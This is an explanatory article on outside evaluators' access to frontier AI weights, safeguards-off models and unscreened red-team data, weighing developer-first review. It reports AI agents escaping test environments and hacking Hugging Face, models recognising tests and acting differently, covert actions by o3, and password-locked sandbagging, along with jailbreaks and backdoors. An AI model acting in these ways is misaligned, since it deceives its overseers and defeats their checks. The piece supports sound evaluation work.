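# Outside access to frontier model weights and unfiltered safety data before the developer has reviewed them

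## What outsiders ask to see, and what developer review means

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test those models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Outside evaluators (people or organisations separate from the developer) want to run their own tests and read the records of the developer's tests. Nearly all of this material is secret, because parts of it would help competitors or criminals and a leak cannot be undone. Someone therefore has to decide whether the developer first reviews the material and removes what it judges too sensitive, or outsiders see it unedited.

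Developers mostly set the terms of outside access themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes access to non-public material as governed by custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees and that give the developer considerable say over when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

Outside access became a pressing question in 2026 because AI agents repeatedly broke out of their test environments. In the most visible case, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. The Decoder reported a call for independent researchers to examine such cases in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that by October Anthropic and OpenAI had pledged to give evaluators access and were negotiating with them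 over who controls the resulting reports.

### The parties

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that measures how much substantial work AI agents can do on their own. Other nonprofits include SecureBio, which tests what models know about biology, and Redwood Research, which works on the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Irregular, which specialises in cybersecurity, and Faculty, which the consultancy Accenture owns, are commercial evaluators. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend. Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that has promoted legislation on independent verification, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the field consists of a few dozen organisations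 worldwide.

The UK government's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that the Royal United Services Institute published with Google's support. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models before release under voluntary agreements. Independent researchers, many of them at universities, often have no contract with a developer and work with whatever models developers sell to the public.

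Developers have their own reasons to want outside testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says it is meant to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about "critical safety capabilities and mitigations" and to protect against blind spots.

### What there is to see

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. The weights exist from the first step of training and keep changing until training stops. During training, the developer saves copies called checkpoints.

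Outsiders who test before a launch generally test checkpoints, since the final version may not exist yet. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, for its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), that outside evaluators received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model may change so much in the last weeks before launch that the evaluator has tested something rather different from what the public gets.

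The public version of a model usually refuses dangerous requests, so it is a poor guide to what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals. Developers therefore also make safeguards-off models for testing. The term can mean that the model was not trained to refuse or that its classifiers are disabled. Refusal training changes the weights, and Charnock and colleagues call a version without it "helpful-only". Classifiers are separate filters that check the model's inputs and outputs, and a developer can disable them without changing the weights.

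METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the outside report on the Hugging Face incident, notes that GPT-5.6 Sol was still not a helpful-only model when OpenAI ran it with the cyber classifiers off. METR later ran into the same classifiers when it used Sol to analyse records of the hack, and called OpenAI's decision to lift them "crucial for our work". A developer can have either a classifiers-off or a helpful-only model well before launch, and can keep using it afterwards.

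Red-team data are the prompts, transcripts and results from deliberate attempts to make a model behave dangerously. Developers' staff and outside evaluators produce them from the first checkpoint worth testing until long after release. A transcript may include the model's raw chain of thought, the text it generates while working toward an answer, which developers may show to outsiders only in summary. Many of the agent transcripts that METR examined ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process.

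Unfiltered safety data consists of red-team data, incident logs and internal test results, with nothing removed. According to Charnock and colleagues, a full set of internal test transcripts might contain information about specific pathogens, methods for building more capable agents around a model, and weak points in its safeguards. Such records pose an information hazard, which is a risk that arises from the spread of true information.

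Evaluators use four terms to describe how much access they have. Black-box access lets them send queries and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further) on their own data. White-box access gives them full use of the weights, activations (the values computed inside the model as it runs) and gradients (the values used to adjust each weight in training). Outside-the-box access covers documents, code, training data, internal results and conversations with staff.

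Depth of access is a poor guide to how dangerous the material is, though. Charnock and colleagues class helpful-only models and raw chains of thought as black-box access, because the evaluator still only enters prompts and reads outputs. The shallowest category therefore includes a model that will answer an attacker's questions.

### Three controls called review

The word "review" covers three different things that a developer can do.

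In screening, the developer checks material and removes some of it before an outsider sees it. The developer may black out a pathogen's name in a transcript or leave a whole folder off the list. Developer-first review is the rule that screening comes before any outside inspection.

The developer approves people and scope earlier, when it chooses the evaluator, the models, the questions and the dates. Trusted access is an arrangement in which the developer admits only vetted people under agreed conditions. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside the developer's premises or systems for a period. Time is also part of the scope, and often the tightest part. NPR reported SecureBio's disclosure that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test the Astra model, and that it got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have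 adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

In publication review, the developer checks an outsider's report before the public sees it. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator may not publish confidential information without the developer's consent. Ordinary technology contracts have similar clauses, but a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that they cause more difficulty in safety evaluations, because the details a developer regards as its crucial intellectual property can be the ones a reader needs to judge the risk.

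A developer can drop one of these controls and keep the others. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI attested that the transcripts it showed METR were unredacted, so it gave up screening within those documents. It kept control of scope by setting the dates under investigation and agreeing with METR on seven questions to investigate. It also kept publication review and could redact any non-public information from the report except the high-level terms of the engagement.

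Anthropic has described nearly the reverse. It told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods and conclusions and decide what to publish, while for new firms it reserves the right to approve reports. It still chooses which evaluators to let in. (Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October, so the account may describe a position that had only just shifted.)

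Some outside testing also doesn't require the developer to approve the testers. Anyone with an account can probe a chatbot that is already on sale and publish the results without asking, subject to the terms of use. But by then the developer has done a great deal of screening. The public sees only the outputs of a model with its refusals and classifiers in place, and none of the internal records. Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments still rely on such public products and public information.

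A demand for access "before review" is therefore ambiguous until the speaker says whether they mean before the developer screens the evidence or before it edits the report. An evaluator who wants unscreened transcripts may accept the developer cutting a sentence from the final report. A journalist who wants an uncensored report may not care whether the evaluator worked from screened files, although perhaps they should, since the evaluator can't report evidence they never saw.

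### Inspecting, holding and publishing

What an outsider does with the material matters as much as what the developer removed from it. An outsider might inspect the material where the developer keeps it, possess a copy that can be used without the developer, or publish it so that anyone can use it that way.

Outsiders can inspect a model in considerable depth without having a copy of it. Charnock and colleagues describe access through an API (a software interface that passes requests to the developer's servers and returns the results) that gives evaluators some grey-box and white-box tools while the weights stay with the developer. Evaluators can also work on site. In arguments about security, it is easy to confuse "white-box access" with having a copy of the model.

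If something goes wrong, a developer can close an account in minutes. It can also ask a university to delete its copy, but even if the university does so in good faith, neither can prove that no second copy exists. After publication, the developer has no specific recipient it can ask to delete the material.

However, the boundary is imperfect. Evaluators can use the word probabilities that a model returns to work out parts of its architecture, such as the width of its internal layers, and Charnock and colleagues cite research in which access to activations and gradients helped outsiders recover internal parameters. Laptop policies also can't stop evaluators from remembering what they have read, so someone who examines several companies in turn might unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having staff observe embedded teams and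 barring those teams from working at two developers at once.

### Three cases

In the first case, an evaluator reads raw transcripts on a company laptop. METR's team did something close to this in July and August 2026, when it spent six days on OpenAI's premises with about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI attested that nobody had removed anything from them, and METR noticed no sign of redaction. But OpenAI's staff had used keyword searches to select the transcripts from a much larger set, and METR could request more data but could not fetch it directly from OpenAI's systems. Such selection can leave gaps even when nobody means to hide anything, so METR sampled 100 messages that the agents had sent and looked for the transcript behind each one.

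The weights could hardly leak from such a visit, because the team couldn't query the main model involved in the incident. But hacking techniques and hints about how OpenAI trains its models could leak through notes, memory or the written report. OpenAI dealt with the report by reviewing it before publication. METR's private version quoted more than 100 raw snippets of chain of thought, and OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property.

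A government institute might query a model before release with its safeguards off. The UK institute has already had pre-release access, receiving an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, seven days before launch, according to miclchen. If a snapshot comes without refusals and classifiers, the developer has chosen the checkpoint and the dates but has screened none of the answers, because they don't exist until the institute asks its questions. The institute's staff may well read this new red-team data before anyone at the company does. Developer-first review makes little sense for such records unless the developer filters each reply before the evaluator sees it, which would defeat the purpose of switching the safeguards off.

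If the institute works through an API, the weights stay with the developer, but the dangerous answers, the prompts that drew them out, and the login could still leak. Hurel and colleagues include stolen credentials and access that persists among their seven categories of security risk. Both apply here, because anyone with a working login can question a model that does not refuse. Charnock and colleagues observe that a dishonest evaluator could do the same and use the model to help with a cyberattack. The developer can limit the damage by logging every query and setting the account to expire, but it can't retrieve answers that have already leaked.

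In the last case, a university receives a copy of the weights, and screening hardly applies. The weights are a list of learned numbers, so the developer can't delete a passage about nerve agents as it could from a transcript. It can choose to send a checkpoint that refuses dangerous requests, but Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* calls such guardrails "trivial to remove" from models whose weights are public. Anybody who stole the university's copy would be in the same position as somebody who had downloaded a public model.

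The developer may have vetted every member of the research group and may hold a veto over the group's paper, but neither control secures a copied file. The file's safety depends on the university's servers and on everyone with a password to them. A leak would release the model itself, and with it every answer the model could give, including those no tester has thought to look for. Open releases suggest that a leaked model would be hard to recall. After the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, people found that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate widely.

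## What each level of access lets an outsider establish

An evaluator who asks for deeper access has to explain what queries alone would miss. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) started much of the current debate on this point. As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside evaluators of the leading proprietary models had only queried them and read limited documentation. The paper argues that such tests can reveal a fault but can't give much assurance that there is none. It adds that a weak assessment could do harm by persuading the public and regulators to trust a model that nobody has properly examined.

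Developers had reasons to prefer shallow access. The same paper cites Google, which claimed while lobbying the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Google gave testing inputs and outputs as an example.

Some academics also see more merit in queries. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) treat black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful assessment. They accept that evaluators often need more, but think evaluators often don't need full access to everything that went into making the model.

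### Queries and outputs

If the developer supplies a safeguards-off model and the raw chain of thought, an evaluator with black-box access can test fairly demanding claims, for example that the model can't write a working exploit for a certain kind of software flaw. One working exploit from the model refutes that claim. Cen and Alur value the directness of this kind of test, because the evaluator can attribute the reply to the system without interpreting its inner workings. The same test works on a model with a different design, and repeating it takes comparatively few resources.

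It is harder to show that a model can't or won't do something. Cen and Alur suggest treating an assessment as a hypothesis test. A regulator sets a default assumption and an acceptable error rate, then uses statistics to work out how much evidence would overturn the assumption. Cen and Alur compare the default assumption to a legal presumption, because whoever wants to overturn it carries the burden of proof.

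Suppose we start by assuming that a model gives dangerous answers to at least one in 1,000 prompts of some kind. If the true rate is p, the probability that n randomly drawn prompts all get safe answers is (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.001, this probability is about 37% for 1,000 prompts, so 1,000 safe answers in a row offer little reassurance. For 3,000 prompts it is just under 5%, so 3,000 safe answers in a row would be enough to reject the assumption at the usual 5% level.

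But the calculation covers only prompts of the kind the evaluator sampled, and attackers search for the one that works. In the extreme case, a model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger phrase appears, and an evaluator who doesn't know the phrase could send millions of prompts without finding it. Casper and colleagues include backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) among the failures that black-box tests don't reliably find. They add that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

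### Word probabilities and fine-tuning

Grey-box access helps evaluators measure rare behaviour. If a model would give a particular harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator would probably miss it in a few hundred samples. But an evaluator who knew which reply to look for could calculate its chance from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Charnock and colleagues also count access to the classifiers' responses as grey-box access, which lets an evaluator tell whether the model or a filter stopped an answer.

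Fine-tuning tests whether the developer has removed a dangerous skill or only trained the model not to display it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. An evaluator limited to queries might well have rated those models highly. The test matters most where customers can fine-tune the model themselves or the weights might leak.

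A negative result from fine-tuning is weaker evidence, because the evaluator may have chosen poor examples or the wrong settings. Casper and colleagues want evaluators to have the developer's code, partly because developers often spend weeks or months finding settings that work. Fine-tuning also doesn't show why a model behaves as it does.

Researchers define these access labels differently. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access, but Charnock and colleagues class it as grey-box unless the evaluator can also define the training objective. A reader who learns only that an evaluator had "grey-box access" therefore can't tell whether the evaluator could fine-tune the model.

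### Activations and gradients

With white-box access, evaluators can search systematically for prompts that elicit forbidden answers, because gradients show which changes to an input would push the model toward such an answer. The search often produces strings that look like gibberish and that a human tester would hardly ever try. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using white-box methods on an open model, then trying the attacks on the closed ones. This is evidence that white-box methods are powerful, but it also means that outsiders can sometimes benefit from them without white-box access to the target model.

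Evaluators can also read activations, and can change them directly without first finding a prompt that would produce the same internal state. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' opinions. Using queries alone, an evaluator could collect examples by comparing the answers that self-described conservatives and liberals receive. An evaluator with access to activations could train a classifier to identify which group a user belongs to from the model's internal state. If no classifier can do this, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander in this way.

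This comes closer to evidence of absence than any set of queries, but it depends on the classifier, since a better one might find what the first missed. The paper concedes that the methods are imperfect and that nobody had yet worked out how to analyse the mechanisms of a large model thoroughly. Even a complete understanding of one model would not establish which version the company runs or with what safeguards.

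### Documents, data and staff

Some safety claims are about what the developer did, such as that it filtered pathogen research out of the training data or that its own tests found nothing alarming. Outside-the-box access lets an evaluator compare these claims with the data, the test reports and the recollections of the people who did the work. Charnock and colleagues point out that full reports and transcripts could reveal that a developer had published only the scores it got with safeguards on, or that a low score reflected an inadequate test. Evaluators may also find unexpected material in the training data. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who found hateful and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked in widely used datasets.

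This kind of access also improves the other tests, because an evaluator who knows what the developer has already tried can look elsewhere. However, an evaluator can't establish from documents what a model will do in a new situation, and sees only what the developer recorded and handed over. Sometimes the developer provides only an assurance. In one assessment, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

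### Two scales

Charnock and colleagues combine access to the model, information and time into three Access Levels.

At AL1, the evaluator has at least 20 business days and can query checkpoints and helpful-only models, read the chain of thought and switch off the classifiers. The developer also provides the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), an outline of the dangerous topics in the training data, details of its safeguards and some claims about its own tests. The paper describes this access as suitable for a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk.

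AL2 adds word probabilities, classifier responses, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data and a detailed description of how the developer ran its tests. It might suit a model that is significantly more capable than the last. AL3 adds activations, gradients, direct access to the classifiers, a breakdown of the training data and the complete internal reports and transcripts. It would give evaluators more than 20 business days and is meant for cases where the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation's result.

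In the paper's view, these levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In January 2026 it judged AL2 feasible for developers and reported that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which measure how far a reader can rely on an outsider's conclusion. At higher levels, the conclusion covers more of the company and depends less on the company's own claims.

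| Level | Time | Access to models | A conclusion it might support | What evaluators could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with chains of thought and logits (raw scores for each possible next word) | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Skills that take sophisticated methods to bring out; undisclosed models |
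| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, with all safeguards removable | The company's own tests give the same results when outsiders repeat them, and staff followed the release rules | Problems in areas the evaluators didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models | The company carried out no secret training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
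| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Inspection of weights, training data and hardware | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 assessment would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 assessment $1 million or more. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time of writing.

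The two scales don't match exactly. An AAL-1 evaluator sees logits, which Charnock and colleagues don't count as black-box access, and a team with full AL3 access to one model could still be unable to draw any conclusions about the company's other models. Both groups reasoned from earlier literature and practice, and neither measured how many more faults evaluators find at each higher level.

### What extra access buys

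In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) try to measure the benefit of access. They describe an evaluator's resources with three quantities: the depth of access ℓ, the number of queries n, and the size p of the evaluator's probe, a small neural network that examines the material and outputs a verdict. For each combination, they train probes and record the best score as P(ℓ, n, p).

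They then draw level curves, which join combinations of access depth and number of queries that give the same score. If a curve runs from deep access with few queries to shallow access with many, the evaluator can make up for shallower access with more queries. If it runs parallel to the access axis, deeper access adds nothing. The shallowest access gives only the model's answer. Deeper levels add its numerical score or word probabilities, and then its hidden layers (the successive stages of its computation), starting with the one nearest the output.

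This was tested on three tasks. In the first, the probe estimated how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups of people. Across 1,650 small classifiers trained for the study, larger probes and more queries each reduced the average error by up to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, so more outputs give a better estimate of it.

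In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Each probe's rating is the probability that it ranks a random dishonest case above a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes that used only the model's yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.5, however many queries the evaluator made. Adding the model's numerical score raised the rating by 0.08 on average, adding the last hidden layer raised it by 0.06, and adding the first hidden layer raised it by 0.05. More queries couldn't replace deeper access in this task, which matters to any evaluator who doesn't trust the developer. But the simulated developer passed on real internal values from the other input, and a more determined one might forge them.

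The third task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. On average, access to one hidden layer raised the score by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe given one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly more than the 0.90 of a probe given 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, the score was 0.98. A developer who refuses full white-box access could perhaps provide most of its value for this task by sharing one hidden layer.

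The probes did much worse on unfamiliar lies, though. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 on the type of lie they had trained on to 0.67 on new types. One new type resembles hiding a dangerous skill, because the model picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. On that type, the probes scored no better than chance for two of the models. Deeper access sometimes lowered scores on new types, possibly because the probes had learned peculiarities of the lies in their training set.

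Goyal and colleagues conclude that regulators should specify access, data and computing power together. Charnock and colleagues are more sceptical of trade-offs, and say some backdoors are very hard to find with queries even if the evaluator has the entire training dataset. The results partly support both, since queries were enough to estimate fairness but were useless against the dishonest developer.

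Unlike a real evaluator, the researchers had every level of access and knew the right answers, which they needed to train and score the probes. Each score is a lower bound on what an evaluator with those resources could achieve, because someone may invent a better probe. None of the three tasks measures a dangerous ability.

### Models that recognise tests

A newer argument for deeper access is that models can often tell when someone is testing them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, where Brundage works, warns that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless in every test and behave differently afterwards. Extra queries wouldn't help if the model recognised those as tests too.

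According to Apollo, some models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark, write in their chain of thought that they are being tested. To find out whether such thoughts affect behaviour, Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed the passages in which o3 recognised a test, the rate of covert actions (here, misbehaviour that the model conceals) rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, and when they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo also reports that Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test recognition in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour.

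Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. According to Apollo, Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview's activations found unspoken recognition at a rate of 6.5%, while the model's chain of thought showed recognition at a rate of 0.8%. A different Anthropic technique, which translates activations into text, found signs of unspoken recognition 16% of the time.

The o3 experiment is the most direct evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, but running it doesn't require full white-box access. The evaluator must be able to edit the model's reasoning, which ordinary customers can't do, but doesn't need activations or gradients. The case for giving outsiders access to activations depends mainly on the findings about models recognising tests without saying so. Those findings come from the developer's own tools, which might misread the model's internal state, and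 a model that recognises a test isn't necessarily hiding anything.

Apollo Research goes further than these rates when it says that evaluators must assume that recognition is always present and materially affects every black-box result. As a precaution this may still be sensible, because an evaluator who sees only outputs can't tell which results it has affected. (Apollo would itself use the access that it recommends.)

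Apollo asks for raw chains of thought, activations, fine-tuning and models with reduced safeguards. If developers can suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested when they run their own tests, outsiders should be able to do the same. More generally, outsiders should get access equivalent to what the developer's staff used, unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary or that something else works as well.

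### A missing skill or a hidden one

Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 cybersecurity tasks, and the developer says it can't solve more. An outside evaluator wants to know whether the model lacks the skill or is holding back, which researchers call sandbagging.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest on this problem involving staff from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits that might arouse suspicion. The opposing team had to work out which models were which.

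The evaluator would start by querying a model with its safeguards off, to rule out refusals, then vary the prompts and read the transcripts. If the score stays at 20, the evaluator still wouldn't know whether the model is sandbagging. The team in the contest spent 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and some probes of the models' activations, and classified only one model correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three harmless models as sandbaggers. Taylor and colleagues blame the team's heavy reliance on transcripts and prompting, which failed because the sandbaggers convincingly imitated a weaker model.

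Next the evaluator would fine-tune the model on a correct solution to one of the tasks and test it on the rest. In the contest, a single correct demonstration restored every sandbagging model to full performance. If the cybersecurity score jumps from 20 to 70, the evaluator has learned that a little training can bring out the skill, and that anyone who stole the weights could do the same. But this doesn't prove that the model was concealing the skill. Harmless models sometimes improved too, and even with training the team classified only two of the five models correctly.

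If the score stays at 20 after fine-tuning, the evaluator has better evidence that the skill is absent. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that hold back because of their own goals. Fine-tuning also worked only with a demonstration from the task on which the model was underperforming. To test for a dangerous skill, the evaluator therefore needs a correct example of it, which may itself be an information hazard.

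Finally, the evaluator could train a probe to detect signs of deception in the model's activations. If the probe reacts to the cybersecurity tasks and not to ordinary ones, the model may be concealing something. The probes in the contest correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tasks, but they also reacted to harmless quirks, such as double negatives, that the opposing team had planted to trigger them. Lie detectors also did badly on unfamiliar lies in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, so a signal from a probe is better treated as a reason to investigate further than as proof of deception.

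How much the remaining doubt matters depends on the decision being made. A developer choosing safeguards against hackers needs to know what the model can do after a little training, whatever the reason for its low score. Someone worried that the model is deceiving its makers also needs to know the reason, and the contest suggests that evaluators can't yet establish it reliably. The contest was also too small to provide an error rate, with only ten models (five of them in a practice round) and one team of investigators.

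### Copying the weights or only using them

The evaluator doesn't need a copy of the weights for any of these steps. Queries can go through an API. For fine-tuning, the evaluator can upload examples and the developer's servers can do the training. OpenAI already offered this to customers for GPT-3.5 when Casper and colleagues wrote their paper. For the last step, the servers can return activations, or run the evaluator's probe and return only its result.

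With what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, an evaluator can run any process on the model indirectly but can't copy its parameters. In their comparison of methods, this allows every test of the model that full white-box access allows, including attacks that use gradients, changes to activations and the study of internal mechanisms. Assessments of documents and training data don't need the weights.

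A 2024 paper described the design of sufficiently flexible and secure APIs as an open research problem, partly because an evaluator could reconstruct a model's weights from some combinations of its internal values.

A copy would also give the evaluator more independence. When the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to watch the tests, cut them short, or serve a different model from the one it claims to. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that the developer can't observe. At AAL-2, their evaluators would also use statistical signatures to check that the tested model is the one the public gets. An evaluator with a copy could work unobserved for as long as necessary, but would still need that check because the developer might have handed over the wrong file.

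## The argument from disclosure that cannot be undone

A leak is permanent, and that fact supports a simple argument for developer-first review:

1. Nobody can recall model weights or hazardous safety data after a leak.
2. Early outside access makes a leak more likely.
3. Screening makes a leak less likely, or at least less harmful.
4. The delay that screening causes costs little.
5. Therefore the developer should screen the material before outsiders see it.

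The argument is only about whether the developer's review should come before outside access. Someone could accept that outsiders should eventually see everything and still want them to wait a few weeks. The argument's premises hold better for some materials and kinds of access than for others.

### What a leak makes permanent

The argument applies best to model weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), released with the weights of two models, warns that determined attackers could train the models to stop refusing or to do harm, and that OpenAI could not then add safeguards or revoke access. The same is true of stolen weights.

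The developer can't recall other leaked material either, but some of it can become less dangerous. If a prompt that gets round a model's refusals leaks, the developer can retrain the model on its own servers or adjust a filter until the prompt stops working. A description of a software flaw is much less useful to hackers once the vendor has fixed the flaw and users have installed the update. A protocol for making a pathogen stays dangerous for much longer.

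Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. One more specific definition, which he draws from environmental economics, considers how much flexibility people keep for an uncertain future. By that measure, a developer loses fairly little flexibility when a jailbreak leaks, because it can still respond in several ways, but it has hardly any way to respond when weights leak.

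### What access and screening change

Early access makes a leak more likely, since any additional reader might be careless, dishonest or hacked. The size of the increase depends partly on how many people can already see the material. If 300 employees can open a folder of transcripts, adding ten equally careful evaluators would raise the risk by about a thirtieth.

The argument also depends on what the evaluators can take away. Inspection might not lead to disclosure, whereas publication discloses everything, so anyone who applies the argument to inspection has to estimate the chance of a leak and discount the harm accordingly.

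Screening mainly reduces the harm a leak would do. If a developer deletes a pathogen's name from a transcript, the transcript is about as likely to leak as before, but the leak would do less damage. This is a problem for the argument because screening helps most with documents, some of which become harmless over time anyway. It does very little for weights, which would do the most lasting damage if they leaked and whose protection depends on security against theft.

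### The value of waiting

Economists showed in the 1970s why it can be better to postpone an irreversible decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that a planner could preserve or develop. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. They reached much the same result. A planner who replaces uncertain future benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if the planner is not averse to risk.

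Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version with two periods. Development in the first period locks in development in the second. A planner who preserves the land for now can choose again in the second period, after learning what each choice is worth. Let B(1, θ) be the second-period benefit of developed land and B(0, θ) that of preserved land, where θ stands for whatever the planner doesn't yet know. The option value of waiting is

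E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

where E means the expected value, an average weighted by probability. The first term is what the planner can expect by learning θ and then choosing. The second is what the planner can expect by choosing now, on averages. The difference is never negative, because a planner who knows θ can always do at least as well as one who had to commit beforehand. (Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, used the averages anyway.)

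People seem to follow this logic to some extent even without doing the algebra. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reports a laboratory experiment that found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect to learn more will commit themselves less.

The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to publish a set of red-team transcripts. The numbers here are invented. There is a 10% chance that the transcripts are hazardous, and publication is worth 10 if they are harmless and −100 if they are hazardous. The expected value of publishing now is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1.

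Suppose instead that the developer waits for a perfect review and publishes the transcripts only if they are harmless. The delay reduces the benefit from 10 to 8, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Without a review, the best choice would have been to keep the transcripts secret, which is worth 0, so the option value is 7.2. The developer gets this value only if it eventually publishes the harmless transcripts, so a review that never finishes is worth no more than secrecy.

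Now suppose that delay also has a cost of its own, c, such as harm from a faulty model that people go on using because nobody outside has seen the evidence. Waiting is then worth 7.2 − c, and publishing now becomes the better choice once c exceeds 8.2. Permanent secrecy offers no way out, since the harm would continue for at least as long. (If c were only the reviewers' wages, secrecy would still be worth 0 and would beat waiting once c passed 7.2.)

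No real review is perfect. If the review misses a share m of hazards, waiting is worth 7.2 − 10m before subtracting any separate loss from delay. That is 5.2 if the review misses a fifth of hazards and 2.2 if it misses half. Publishing now becomes better when the loss from delay reaches 6.2 in the first case and 3.2 in the second, compared with 8.2 for a perfect review. If the review misses a fifth of hazards and also wrongly blocks a quarter of harmless transcripts, waiting is worth 0.75 × 7.2 − 2 = 3.4. With these numbers, even a rather poor review is better than immediate publication, unless the loss from delay is large.

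The calculation comes out differently for private inspection. Suppose evaluators could read the unscreened transcripts now, that this would be worth 5 whether or not the transcripts are hazardous, and that there is a 2% chance of a leak. The expected harm is 0.02 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.2, so inspection is worth 4.8, and the developer can still review the transcripts before publishing them. If the evaluators instead received a copy of the weights of a safeguards-off model, the hazard would be certain and a leak might do 1,000 of harm. With the same 2% chance of a leak, the expected harm would be 20, which outweighs the benefit. Most of the disagreement about early inspection is therefore about the chance of a leak and the harm it would do, and few people can claim to know either precisely.

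### What delay costs

Waiting has an option value only if somebody learns something in the meantime. The OECD explicitly lists this as a condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. A developer gains nothing by delaying outside access for a month if the transcripts sit unread, or if its staff read every page but lack the expertise to recognise a dangerous passage.

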